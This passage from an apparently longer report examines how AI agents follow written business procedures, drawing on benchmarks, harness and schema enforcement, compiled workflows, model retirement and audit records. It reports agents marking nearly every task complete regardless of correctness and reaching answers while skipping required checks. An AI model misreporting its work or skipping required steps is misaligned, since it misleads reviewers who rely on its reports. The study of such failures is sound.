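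Pasting procedures becomes impractical once an organisation has dozens of them. Many organisations now package each one as a skill, a format that Anthropic introduced in 2025. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with the skill's name and a one-line description, followed by the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent normally sees only the names and descriptions at first, and opens the full file when a skill seems relevant. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills, and the typical SKILL.md was only about 1,200 tokens long.

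A company with a very large library of SOPs can let the agent search it. Ordinary search tools cut documents into passages and return those closest in meaning to the request, which works poorly for SOPs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOPRAG* that a passage can be separated from the heading that shows which machine it applies to. The same symptom, such as overheating, may also call for different procedures depending on the cause. Their system first narrows the search by title and summary. It then uses three maps of the library, which link procedures to equipment, causes to symptoms, and steps to the steps that follow. It performed better than ordinary search in their tests across four industrial domains, though AI agents wrote the test questions.

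### SOP-Bench

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SOP-Bench*, test how well agents follow business procedures. The benchmark has 2,411 tasks in 12 domains, including patient intake, customer service and the classification of dangerous goods. The team, mostly from Amazon, built it in five steps:

1. A domain expert drafts a procedure and describes the job.
2. A language model lists the data fields and their permitted values. For example, smoking status can only be "never", "former" or "current".
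3. The model revises the procedure to match the list, which replaces vague phrases such as "preferred methodology".
4. The model generates test cases with correct answers, then the tools that the agent will use.
5. The team adds realistic clutter, such as redundant paragraphs, irrelevant data and tools that look alike.

Experts check the model's work throughout, but it is uncertain how much of the wording is theirs. In the first version of the benchmark, published under the same title, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) described the procedures as synthetic and had a model write them from a short brief. According to the 2026 paper, experts wrote them, but the recorded lengths of the ten procedures that appear in both versions are unchanged.

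An agent succeeds if its final answer matches the correct one, whether or not it followed the steps. The tools return stored responses, so every agent sees the same facts.

Nandi and colleagues compared two agent designs. A function-calling agent reads the procedure and calls tools until it has an answer. A ReAct agent also writes out its reasoning before each call. The table shows selected success rates for Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model.

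| Procedure | Function calling | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 92% | 100% |
| Aircraft inspection | 45% | 97% |
| Detecting faked web traffic | 79% | 60% |
| Business verification | 43% | 31% |
| Content flagging | 36% | 27% |
| Average of all 13 procedures | 68% | 72% |

Nearly all of ReAct's lead comes from aircraft inspection. The two designs differ by less than half a point on average over the other 12 procedures, so a company would learn more by testing both on its own procedure than by choosing the one with the better average. The agents marked almost every task as complete, whether or not the answer was right.

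Newer models did not always do better. With the ReAct design, success fell from 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus to 69.4% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 68.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. With function calling, the three were within two percentage points of each other. The paper's abstract compares Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is weaker evidence because they belong to different product tiers. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are little guide to how current models perform, but testing again before switching models is worthwhile regardless of these scores.

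Scores on the benchmark have risen since the 2025 version, in which function-calling agents averaged 27% and ReAct agents 48%. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reports success rates of about 88% with Kimi K2.5 and 66% with the much smaller Ministral 3 8B, in tests from July and August 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures, corrected several and left out two domains.

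Schabert and Peters dropped one of those domains, warehouse inspection, because of a bug. In 62 of its 150 cases, a tool's response contradicted the answer key, so an agent that relied on the tool could score at most 59%. Nandi and colleagues report a best score of 69% in this domain. Either their agents gained points by not relying on the tool, or their 200 cases differed from these 150.

### What a rewrite changes

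In a larger version of the refund rewrite, Schabert and Peters reworded the benchmark's procedures using the keywords of RFC 2119. In this 1997 internet engineering standard, MUST marks absolute requirements, SHOULD marks recommendations and MAY marks options. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% with the original text to 83% with the rewritten text.

The keywords alone made almost no difference in early trials. The gain came when the rewrite also named the exact tool for each step, stated the decision thresholds and covered the edge cases. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since Schabert and Peters corrected faulty procedures after trial runs on the same tasks they later reported results on.

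The clearer text also made it easier for the agent to skip steps. Schabert and Peters call a correct answer ungrounded if the agent used fewer than half of the expected tools. With DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1% after the rewrite. That share was far higher for business verification, at 31% to 49% for the four models they tested. A refund agent would do the same if it read "cracked lid" and paid €80 without opening the photograph. A reviewer who checked only the amount would not notice that the agent had never looked at the evidence the rule requires.

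### With and without a procedure

SOP-Bench gives every agent a procedure, so it cannot show what difference a procedure makes. Li and colleagues ran agents on 87 tasks with and without human-written skills. They used 18 combinations of model and harness, ran each task three times in each condition, and marked the results with fixed tests. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. On office tasks, which are the closest to refund work, success rose from 40.5% to 53.0%.

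Written instructions alone may not explain the gain, because many skills also included working scripts. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also object that the skills fitted their tasks unusually well. One task was to find the days on which rivers flooded, and its three skills included the name of the data service, the address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting flood days. Li and colleagues say they rejected skills containing task-specific answers.

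Liu and colleagues then made 84 of the tasks progressively more realistic, using a library of about 34,000 public skills. The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Matching skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% |
| Matching skills, left to the agent to load | 51.2% |
| Matching skills mixed with others | 43.5% |
| Library that includes the matching skills | 40.1% |
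| Library without the matching skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

When the agent could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the matching ones in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when other skills were mixed in. When the library lacked the matching skills, the two other models did slightly worse than with no skills. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the right skill, but each task in their study came with only the skills meant for it.

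A refund desk is closer to the top of the table because it writes its procedure for the exact task. It can also have the harness load the procedure every time, so the agent can't overlook it.

In three of Li and colleagues' combinations, an agent wrote its own skills before a fresh session attempted the task, and the success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. *SupChain-Bench*, by Guan, Liu and Cao, reports a contrary result from supply-chain work, where an agent that wrote its own procedures made the most consistent tool calls of those tested.

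An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit from procedures. In *SOP-Agent*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned SOPs into decision graphs and used them to guide GPT-4 through household tasks in a text-based game. The success rate rose from 84.3% to 88.8%, or six more games out of 134. The agent sometimes ignored the procedure. For example, it tended to pick up the desk lamp when told to pick up another object and examine it under the lamp.

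Most of these studies measure average success, which can rise while an agent becomes less repeatable. Suppose an agent has a 34% chance of passing each task without a procedure and a 50% chance with one. Its outcome consistency, on the measure from the previous section, falls from 0.10 to 0, because its results are as unpredictable as a coin toss. Now suppose instead that the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, and the procedure makes it always pass a sixth of the tasks that it used to fail, counted as a share of all tasks. The average rises by about the same amount, but the agent remains perfectly consistent. The averages that Li and colleagues report are not enough to tell these cases apart.

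Schabert and Peters report how often agents used the most common sequence of tools, which ranged from 53% of runs for Ministral to 74% for Kimi. But they ran each task only once, so the figures come from comparing different cases, some of which rightly need different steps. The desktop experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gives better evidence on repeatability. In that experiment, clearer instructions raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts.

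### Longer procedures

A longer procedure can cover more exceptions, but it also gives the agent more to read and more chances to make a mistake. Li and colleagues found that standard-length skills raised success by 21.5 points and compact ones by 19.0, while the most comprehensive raised it by only 0.7. These skills belonged to different tasks, so something other than length may explain part of the gap.

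SOP-Bench has two versions of a procedure for detecting referral fraud. The harder version is about 70% longer, uses six tools instead of three, and has seven possible outcomes instead of three. Claude 4 Opus was about equally accurate on both but took 34% to 51% longer on the harder one. In Schabert and Peters' tests, which counted a correct answer only if the run used at least half of the expected tools, the three larger models lost 3 to 6 percentage points on the harder version, while the smaller Ministral fell from 95% to 60%. Businesses that want to save money with a small model therefore have good reason to test it on their longest procedure.

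Length is only one reason models struggle to follow written procedures. *SOP-Maze* (2025) tested 18 models on 397 tasks from 23 real business settings and identified three main kinds of failure: taking the wrong path through a procedure, handling messy conversation poorly, and miscalculating.

Extra tools also make agents fail more often. On SOP-Bench's longest procedure, video labelling, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 37% of tasks with only the six tools it needed, and in 21% when Nandi and colleagues added 20 others. Older models show the same pattern on *SOPBench* (2025), a separate benchmark with almost the same name. GPT-4o-mini passed 44% of its tasks with the full list of tools and 70% with an "oracle" list, presumably one limited to the right tools.

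### What procedures miss

Procedures leave out what their readers already know. Nandi and colleagues give the example of a Texas clinic whose SOP tells staff to verify a patient's insurance at two separate steps, without explaining how to verify it or why they should do it twice. Experienced staff presumably know both, but an agent has to guess, and may guess differently each time.

It is better to add only the knowledge that real cases show to be missing than to write everything down, since the most comprehensive skills helped little. Each time the refund agent sends a case to a clerk under step 5, it notes what was unclear. If the same point keeps coming up, the next version of the procedure should clarify it.

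Procedures also go out of date. Suppose the shop raises its limit from €100 to €150, but an old copy of the refund skill stays in the library. An agent that finds the old copy will apply the wrong limit every time. The shop can give each version a number and a start date, withdraw old copies, and record which version every run used. It can then list every case an agent handled under the wrong version. Somebody still has to review the rules regularly, because these steps do not stop them from going out of date.

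A more serious objection is that an agent may apply a rule where a person would stop. Suppose 400 customers report cracked grinders in one morning, each with a clear photograph. Every case passes step 4. A clerk would notice the pattern after a dozen or so and call the supplier, but an agent that handles one request per run never sees the other 399.

The shop could add a condition that sends cases to a clerk once more than 20 customers have reported damage to the same product in a day. The agent would need a tool to count the reports, but it could then apply the condition the same way every time. But nobody can list every such situation in advance. A catch-all such as "ask a clerk about anything unusual" covers the rest, but it brings back the problem with "refund if reasonable", because the agent may judge the same case unusual in one run and not in another. This inconsistency is less harmful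 if the catch-all is used only to stop payments, never to approve them. The shop can also include a few unusual cases in its tests and count how often the agent stops.

Sometimes the procedure itself is wrong. One procedure that Schabert and Peters used had the agent check whether a customer's case needed escalation before checking whether it was already resolved, so the agent escalated resolved cases. They found the fault because their system had recorded the result of each step; from the final answers alone, they would have learned only that many were wrong.

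A shop could also record each time its agent deviates from a procedure, as medicine manufacturers do with deviations from theirs. The record would include the step, the version of the procedure, what the agent did instead, and a clerk's judgment of whether the agent or the procedure was at fault. A step skipped once in a thousand runs suggests a mistake by the agent, but a hundred deviations at the same step suggest that the shop should check how that step is worded.

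## Procedures enforced by software

An agent that has read the rule to open the photograph before paying a refund can still pay without opening it. The harness can prevent this by withholding the payment tool until the agent has opened the photograph. Software then enforces that step whether or not the model follows its instructions.

Agents skip steps often enough to make enforcing procedures with software worthwhile. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks with procedure manuals, running each task five times. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent either had not made a required call with the right arguments or had not used a tool mentioned in a rule about the order of steps. Weaker models often changed a record before looking anything up. Software that enforces the order of tool calls would prevent many of these errors, though it cannot by itself supply the right arguments.

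### Four designs for the same refund

With a free agent, the refund procedure is only text in the model's instructions, and the model chooses every step and amount itself.

A finite-state harness splits the task into named states, such as "look up order", "open photograph", "decide" and "pay", and permits only certain moves between them. In each state, the model gets the instructions for that step and one tool. The model cannot pay early because it gets the payment tool only in the last state. But it still writes the arguments of the payment call, so it could deduct the fee and send €72.

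Another design lets the model propose a call or a whole plan, and runs the proposal only if it matches a schema. A schema is a machine-readable description of what is valid, including the required fields, their types and their permitted values. A schema for the payment call might require an order number, an amount above zero and the currency "EUR", so an incorrect payment of €72 would pass. A schema for the whole plan can also require the amount to equal the price returned by the order lookup, so the plan to pay €72 would fail before any money moved.

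The model has the least choice when it is used once, to write an ordinary program. People test the program, which then handles requests without the model. Code can apply the €100 limit, count the 14 days and pay the price on the order record. It cannot easily judge a photograph, so for that step the program would ask a model whether the picture clearly shows damage and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

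| Difference between two runs | Free agent | Fixed states | Whole plan checked | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pays before opening the photograph | possible | prevented | prevented | prevented |
| One pays €72 instead of €80 | possible | possible | prevented | prevented |
| They judge a blurred photograph differently | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| The emails are worded differently | possible | possible | possible | prevented if the program uses a template |

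"Prevented" means only that two runs will not differ in this way, not that either is correct.

Two runs can still interpret the blurred photograph differently under every design, because a model has to interpret it. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes the same limit in scientific computing. Its system guarantees that identical intents produce identical workflows, but a model still has to work out the intent from what the researcher wrote.

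### Reminders and gates

A good reminder might work as well as enforcement and be easier to build. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared reminders with enforcement in simulated procurement projects. A user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some, and sometimes mentioned a finished step without wanting it done again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B when it did not reason in writing before each turn.

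| What the agent received | Projects completed without error |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| A direct instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused forbidden steps | 98% |

In one project, the agent with the checklist noted that a step was already marked as done and then repeated it. An agent that did this at a refund desk would pay the customer €80 a second time.

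The 98% reflects the gate more than the agent. A trivial program with no memory, which attempted every step the user mentioned, scored 99% behind the same gate because the gate made its wrong attempts harmless.

*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) offers a reason why reminders are weak. A rule in the prompt competes with the conversation and other instructions, while software can check the rule against the business records before the model sees the option. The shop could hide the refund skill whenever the order record already says "refunded".

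Researchers disagree about whether better models will make gates unnecessary. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that they will not, because a procedure must be guaranteed to repeat, branch and stop correctly, and a model that chooses words by probability cannot guarantee this. Zhang, Kweon and Han's results partly support this view. When the same large model reasoned before each turn, direct instructions did about as well as the gate, but the conversation and the checklist remained less reliable.

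Gates helped less in two outside tests. On airline customer-service tasks, a gate built from the airline's policy raised the large model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller model, which rarely broke the policy and failed for other reasons. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise from ordinary text that a task is due, showing the agent the record worked as well as the gates or better. When the software enforced its own interpretation of the text, the smaller model did worse than with the conversation alone.

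The refund procedure has rules of both kinds. A gate can reliably check whether the shop has already refunded an order, because that fact is in a database. Deciding whether "I nicked my thumb on the lid" counts as an injury takes a judgement about language, and a gate that gets it wrong will override an agent that got it right.

### A harness tested over 1,200 runs

Zhang, Kweon and Han measured success, whereas Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested whether a harness makes runs more alike. Dhage used two invented tasks. In one, the agent calculated expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid. In the other, it classified the ten clauses of a contract by keyword. Both tasks had four steps in a fixed order: load the data, validate them, calculate or classify, and report.

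Two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, did each task 100 times under each of three conditions:

- The free agent could call its tools as it liked.
- The first harness fixed the sequence of states, required one particular tool in each, checked the tool's output, and allowed a limited number of retries before stopping the run.
- The full harness also made the model submit a plan listing each state and its tool. Software rejected any plan that did not match the fixed sequence, and no tool ran until a plan passed.

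Dhage's main measure is the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common record. The last two columns compare the full harness with the free agent.

| Task and model | Free agent | First harness | Full harness | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | −14.8% | −14.2% |
| Contract, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −16.7% | −24.7% |
| Loans, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 | −15.9% | +47.0% |
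| Contract, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 | −16.5% | +41.4% |

The first harness significantly improved one of the four combinations and significantly worsened two. With the full harness, the paper's table shows 1.00 for three combinations and 0.98 for one, but its abstract gives 1.00 for all four. In the combination that reached 0.98, Qwen twice failed to call the required tool even after several retries.

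Most of the variation in these figures comes from how the models worded their plans. The record included the plan in the model's own words, so "load_document" and "Load Document" counted as a mismatch. When Dhage scored each part of the record separately, the tools, states and outputs of successful runs matched almost perfectly, even for the free agent. Dhage attributes the first harness's mixed results to chance differences in wording. But a fall from 0.56 to 0.38 is more than chance would usually produce in 100 runs, so the first harness may also have made Gemma's wording less uniform.

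The full harness removed the variation partly by changing what it recorded. It logged a standard version of each plan that passed instead of the model's text. The fixed sequence allowed only one valid plan, so every run that passed logged the same one. Leaving the plan's wording out of the free agent's record would probably have brought its scores close to 1.00 as well. Dhage does not report that comparison, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from a change in what the agents did.

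The harness also had little to correct in these tasks. The agents succeeded in at least 97% of runs under every condition, and a short program could do either task without a model. The agents in Yagubyan's tests varied more in their choice of tools, so a harness might help more there. By the rule of three, even a perfect score over 100 runs is compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 3%.

The full harness used fewer tokens than the free agent in every combination, and only 2% to 5% more than the first harness. Qwen was faster with the full harness than without one, but Gemma took over 40% longer. Dhage suspects that Gemma had to rewrite its plan more often, but did not count the retries.

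### Checking the whole plan

Suppose a customer has two orders, numbered 1042 and 1024. The agent looks up order 1042, opens the photograph attached to order 1024, and refunds order 1042. Each call contains a real order number, so a schema that checks one call at a time would accept all three.

*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes *schema-gated orchestration* to catch errors of this kind. Software checks the complete plan, including the links between steps, before any step runs. For the refund, the schema would require the photograph, the price and the payment to belong to the same order. The paper's example is a plan that loads a dataset and, in the next step, trains a statistical model on columns the dataset does not contain.

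The model can still talk freely with the customer while it prepares the plan. If the plan has no photograph, the software reports the missing field and the model asks the customer for one. An approved plan is also easy to review because it is a short, versioned object that a person can read before it runs and store afterwards.

The evidence so far covers demand for such a system but not its performance. Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from nine companies and one consultancy. The experts wanted both reproducible computation and the freedom to try alternatives. The researchers then used three language models, in 15 sessions, to score 20 existing systems on how strictly each controls execution and how freely users can converse with it. No system scored near the top on both. The models' scores agreed closely, but models can share misconceptions. Eight of the ten authors work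 for Intellegens, a software company whose customers supplied the interviewees. The researchers have not measured a deployed system and call doing so their most pressing next step.

They acknowledge that a schema-gated system can do only what its library of tools and workflows covers. Someone has to write, test and update that library, which is hardest in new areas where people most need flexibility. A schema also does not check whether a valid action is appropriate. An €80 refund for a scratched grinder would satisfy every rule about fields and order numbers, whether or not it should be paid. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes similar checks for laboratory instruments. It calls the property they provide "bounded execution" and says explicitly that this is not safety.

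### Putting the method into code

A schema limits the requests a model can make. An organisation can go further by putting the whole method inside a tool, so the model only selects the tool and fills in a few values. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, did this for a doctoral student who studies the light that semiconductor films emit. The tool takes minutes to analyse a set of measurements, which took her about two weeks by hand.

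The developers asked her 30 questions about her method, and seven of her answers contradicted the version they had already built. For example, that version rejected curves with a quality score below 0.95, while she judged curves by eye and accepted anything above about 0.90. Nobody had written these details down. The first version would have repeated the seven mistakes on every run.

Adamidis and colleagues then analysed one dataset four times on each of four platforms to find an exponent that describes how the light's intensity grows with the power of the source.

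| Platform | Exponent over four runs |
|---|---|
| Their tool | 1.025 each time |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.899 to 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.001 to 1.025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no valid result |

GPT-5.5 changed its method between runs, finding one peak in the first and two in the others. Even the tool was not strictly deterministic. One of its output files differed from two others in the fifth decimal place of a coefficient.

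However, the comparison was uneven because the tool contained the student's procedure, while the commercial models received an ordinary request and had to choose a method themselves. Some of their variation may therefore come from not knowing the procedure, and giving it to them in writing might have removed that variation. A test of enforcement would have to give the same procedure to one agent as text and to another as a tool.

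In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the program. The model runs once, filling in the business rules within a template that programmers have already tested. The result must then pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run, and a comparison with known correct answers. After that, code controls every branch and retry. The program may still call a model for a narrow task, but the form of that call is fixed in advance.

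The first test used 400 requests in which a system had to choose a function and extract its arguments. The programs for 384 of them were correct. The other 16 ran without errors but gave wrong answers, and only the comparison with known answers caught them. An organisation without such answers would have put all 16 into use. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, compared with 552 for each direct request to the model, so a program saved tokens after about 17 uses. Repeated runs of the programs always matched, while repeated direct requests matched 95% of the time.

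The second test, on 5,680 scanned invoices, is closer to office work. A program that searched for fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of key fields correctly. When the program called a model to read each field, accuracy rose to 80.0%, the same as when the model processed the invoice directly. The surrounding code made the process faster and raised accuracy on individual invoice lines from 74.5% to 80.4%. But one key field in five was still wrong, and Trooskens and colleagues do not report whether a second run would have extracted the same values. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, the company behind the system.

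Another option is to build the program from records of past runs. In *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026), a model separates the steps a task needs from retries and dead ends. For requesting money through a payment app, this reduced 34 recorded calls to 11. On held-out examples, the workflow passed 15 of 21 checks. The failing example needed a branch that was absent from the records, and the workflow stopped with a request for help. For another task, the compiler produced no workflow because the records did not establish how to carry out an irreversible step.

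El Yadouni and Li warn that their compiler can give different results from one run to the next, because a model does the compiling. The same applies whenever a model writes a program. Two attempts could produce refund programs that are each repeatable but give different results from each other. The shop therefore has to keep one program and test it, and test again if it asks for a new one.

### What commercial products leave open

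Two vendors' documentation describes a similar division between fixed and variable parts. According to *Deterministic execution*, part of Sema4.ai's documentation, each published version of a workflow has a fixed sequence of steps and fixed types of input and output. Summaries, replies and the model's reasoning notes may vary, and the platform does not fix the random seed or the model version for free text. Values can also vary within a fixed type. For example, in a field that records whether the goods were damaged, a model could enter "true" on one run and "false" on the next.

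Salesforce's guide to controlling its Agentforce agents, by Kharrat and van Leuken, describes scripts that can force an action before or after the model's turn, choose a branch based on a stored value, or move the conversation to another part of the agent. Within that part, the model reasons as usual unless the script constrains it further. Staff can also write a rule in ordinary language, such as refusing returns on orders older than 30 days, and the product translates it into a script. The script applies the rule the same way every time, including any translation error, so someone should read or test the script before it goes live.

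### Stable tasks and unforeseen cases

Enforcement suits tasks that rarely change and whose cases someone can list in advance. Refunds for damaged goods are a reasonable candidate because a few questions settle most of them. Adamidis and colleagues see less benefit when an approximate answer is enough or the researcher has not yet chosen a method.

As with a written procedure, the author of the workflow makes judgements that would otherwise fall to the agent running it, and may make them months before the case arrives. The author of a software workflow may also be a model. In an example from Trooskens and colleagues, an insurer decides whether to cover a drug for diabetes and obesity. A model extracts four facts from the patient's chart. Code then approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient has a body-mass index of at least 30 and has tried other treatments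 without success. Otherwise, it denies the request.

If the model misses a diagnosis that the doctor phrased unusually, the code may deny the request and record that the patient "does not meet criteria". The record would look complete, and every similar chart might produce the same error. The specification also requires a check that the body-mass index is between 10 and 100, but the program printed in the paper instead checks whether a blood-sugar value is plausible. The body-mass check may be in the extraction step, but the paper does not print that step, so a reviewer could not confirm this from the paper.

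The last line of a workflow determines what happens to cases its author did not foresee. The refund procedure sends them to a clerk, which causes a delay, while the insurance program denies them. *Auto* (2026) describes a third option, in which a guard passes unfamiliar requests back to the full agent. This keeps the service flexible, but the strangest cases then go to the least repeatable part of the system, so a reviewer would need to sample them separately.

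Fixed workflows also rule out useful improvisation. If the order system is down, a fixed sequence that starts by querying it would retry and then stop, even if the customer's email contains the order number. The shop can avoid this by enforcing only the steps where a mistake would be serious, such as checking for an earlier refund and setting the amount. In *Dynamic AI Workflow Orchestration in Practice*, Elnashar, White and Schmidt (2026) recommend starting with fixed templates and adding free planning later, based on their experience deploying such systems in industry.

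The shop can check whether its list of cases covers enough requests by counting how many reach a clerk. If 1,000 of its 20,000 monthly refunds do, the workflow handles most requests. If 8,000 do, the task is less predictable than the workflow's author thought. A low count is reassuring only if the workflow sends unforeseen cases to clerks, since a program that denies every request it does not recognise would send them none.

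## Reconstructing and re-running past work

Suppose the refund agent handled a return in mid-September 2026 and paid the customer €72 after deducting the 10% fee. In mid-December the customer complains that the grinder had a cracked lid and that the shop still owes €8. By then the order record reads "refunded", the shop has revised its policy, the agent uses a different tool to look up orders, and the provider has withdrawn the model. A reviewer who gives the request to the current agent will learn what that agent would pay now, but not whether the September payment was right.

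To judge that payment, the reviewer has to establish what the agent knew and did, and which rules applied. That depends on what the shop saved at the time. The shop can keep its own policy indefinitely, but the model's provider changes and withdraws models on its own schedule.

### Models with an end date

Version pinning means choosing an exact version of each component instead of taking whichever is newest. The shop can pin its policy, harness and tools by numbering each version and keeping a copy. It can pin the model by requesting a dated version, such as the version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the date 29 September 2025 in its name. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the provider points to different versions over time. For example, Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases that automatically move to each new stable version.

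A pinned model is available only as long as the provider runs it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires, and requests to it fail afterwards. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. If the refund agent used that model in mid-September, before the notice, the model would be gone by mid-December. Sixty days is shorter than the three months between the payment and the complaint, so a shop can lose a model in that time even if it reads every notice.

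Other providers' models have similar lifespans. Google Cloud retired one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after releasing it. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-5 version of 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that customers lose any variant they have trained when OpenAI deprecates the underlying model. Software for building agents expires too. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder to shut down on 30 November 2026, and Google set an end date of 5 October for the May 2026 preview of its Antigravity agent.

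Even a complete copy of the September request may not work with the replacement model. Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 in place of Sonnet 4.5, but its models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if the request sets the temperature to anything other than the default. A reviewer who changed only the model's name in a request with a temperature of zero would therefore get an error instead of an answer.

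The reviewer may still find a model that Anthropic has retired on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, which set their own retirement dates. An organization that needs the same model for years would do better to run one whose files it can download and keep. It would also have to keep the serving software and suitable chips.

### Changes behind the same name

A dated model name does not guarantee unchanged behaviour. In 2025 a developer requested the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March and received a response labelled with the 6 May version, according to *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Developers in the thread objected that Google had redirected their requests without warning. Software that logged only the requested name would have recorded the wrong model, but logging the name in the response would have revealed the change.

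Sometimes even the returned model name doesn't help in reconstructing past work. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although customers were still using the same models.

| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic began the repair on 4 September | worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
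| Wrong settings on some servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler fault in the selection of tokens | Haiku 3.5, from late August to 4 September; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | the most probable token sometimes dropped out |

Anthropic's regular tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A shop's own tests might have missed it too. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a daily test of 50 requests has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

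Rerunning a suspicious request would not have settled whether the compiler fault had affected it, because the fault came and went with the batch size, the calculations that ran before it, and even whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

A later reviewer may know about faults that had not been explained when the work was first checked. Anthropic explained the faults only on 17 September 2025, when its status notice *Model output quality* (2025) declared the incident over. Anyone who had stored the time of each run could then list the runs from the affected dates. A matching date shows only that a fault could have affected the run, so the reviewer still has to read the stored response.

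### What a run record contains

The table lists what the shop would need to keep for each refund. The last row includes a hash, a short string that a formula computes from a piece of data. In practice, any change to the data gives a different hash.

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run number, times, and who or what started the run | Which run was this, and did it coincide with a known fault? |
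| The customer's message and photographs as they stood at the time | What did the customer ask for, and with what evidence? |
| Full text and version of the policy and procedure | Which rules applied that day? |
| Every request to the model as the software sent it, including instructions, tool descriptions and settings | What information did the model have? |
| The model version requested, the version named in the response, and the platform | Which model answered? |
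| Every model response in full | What did the model propose? |
| Every tool call with its arguments, result and time | What facts did the agent obtain, and what did it change? |
| Versions of the harness, tools and other software | Which programs turned the model's text into actions? |
| Checks, refusals and retries | What did the software block or correct? |
| Approvals, with what the approver saw | Who accepted the result, and on what basis? |
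| The payment service's own receipt | Did the money move, and only once? |
| A link from each step to the one that triggered it | Why did this step happen? |
| A hash of every item | Has anyone altered the record since? |

Some agents need fuller records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, also includes what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, and the messages agents send each other.

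The record has to hold copies of the facts, because a link to the live database shows only what the database contains now. Suppose the customer first wrote only that the grinder "wasn't right", and sent a photograph of the cracked lid the day after the refund. The customer's file now contains both, so a reviewer who opened it in December would think the agent had ignored the photograph. The stored copy shows that the agent had nothing to suggest damage. The shop can then pay the €8 without treating the refund as the agent's error, though it may want the procedure to have the agent ask what "wasn't right" means.

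Refusals and retries are easy to leave out of a reconstruction because they do not appear in the result. If a gate blocked three payment attempts before the agent opened the photograph, the agent may need attention even if the payment was correct.

### Replay, re-execution and fresh runs

With a good record, the reviewer can rerun the September refund in three ways. People may call all three "reproducing" the run, but the reviewer would use each to answer a different question.

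| Operation | What runs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | the harness, with stored responses in place of the model and the tools | the record and the software agree |
| Re-execution | the recorded actions, without the model | those actions produce the recorded result |
| Fresh run | the model, which chooses its own actions again | the present system would do the same |

In a replay, the harness receives the model's stored September response and processes it again. This can show where the €72 came from. If the response contains a payment call for €72, the model chose the amount. If it contains a call for €80 and the harness still pays €72, the code deducted the fee. If the replay ends differently from the record, the software has changed or the record is incomplete.

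To re-execute the work, the reviewer loads the September order into a test copy of the database and repeats the recorded lookups and the payment, using a test version of the payment service. If a lookup returns a different price from the recorded one, either the tool has changed or the record is wrong.

Of the three, only a fresh run tests a model's judgement, and it tests the current model. If today's agent pays €80, the new model, the revised policy, the new lookup tool or chance could explain the difference. The reviewer can restore the old policy and the old facts one at a time and run each combination several times. This is worth doing if the shop wants to know how its agent will treat similar requests. To check the old refund, the reviewer can apply the September policy to the stored facts by hand, as an auditor does in re-performance, without running the agent.

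### Replay from an event log

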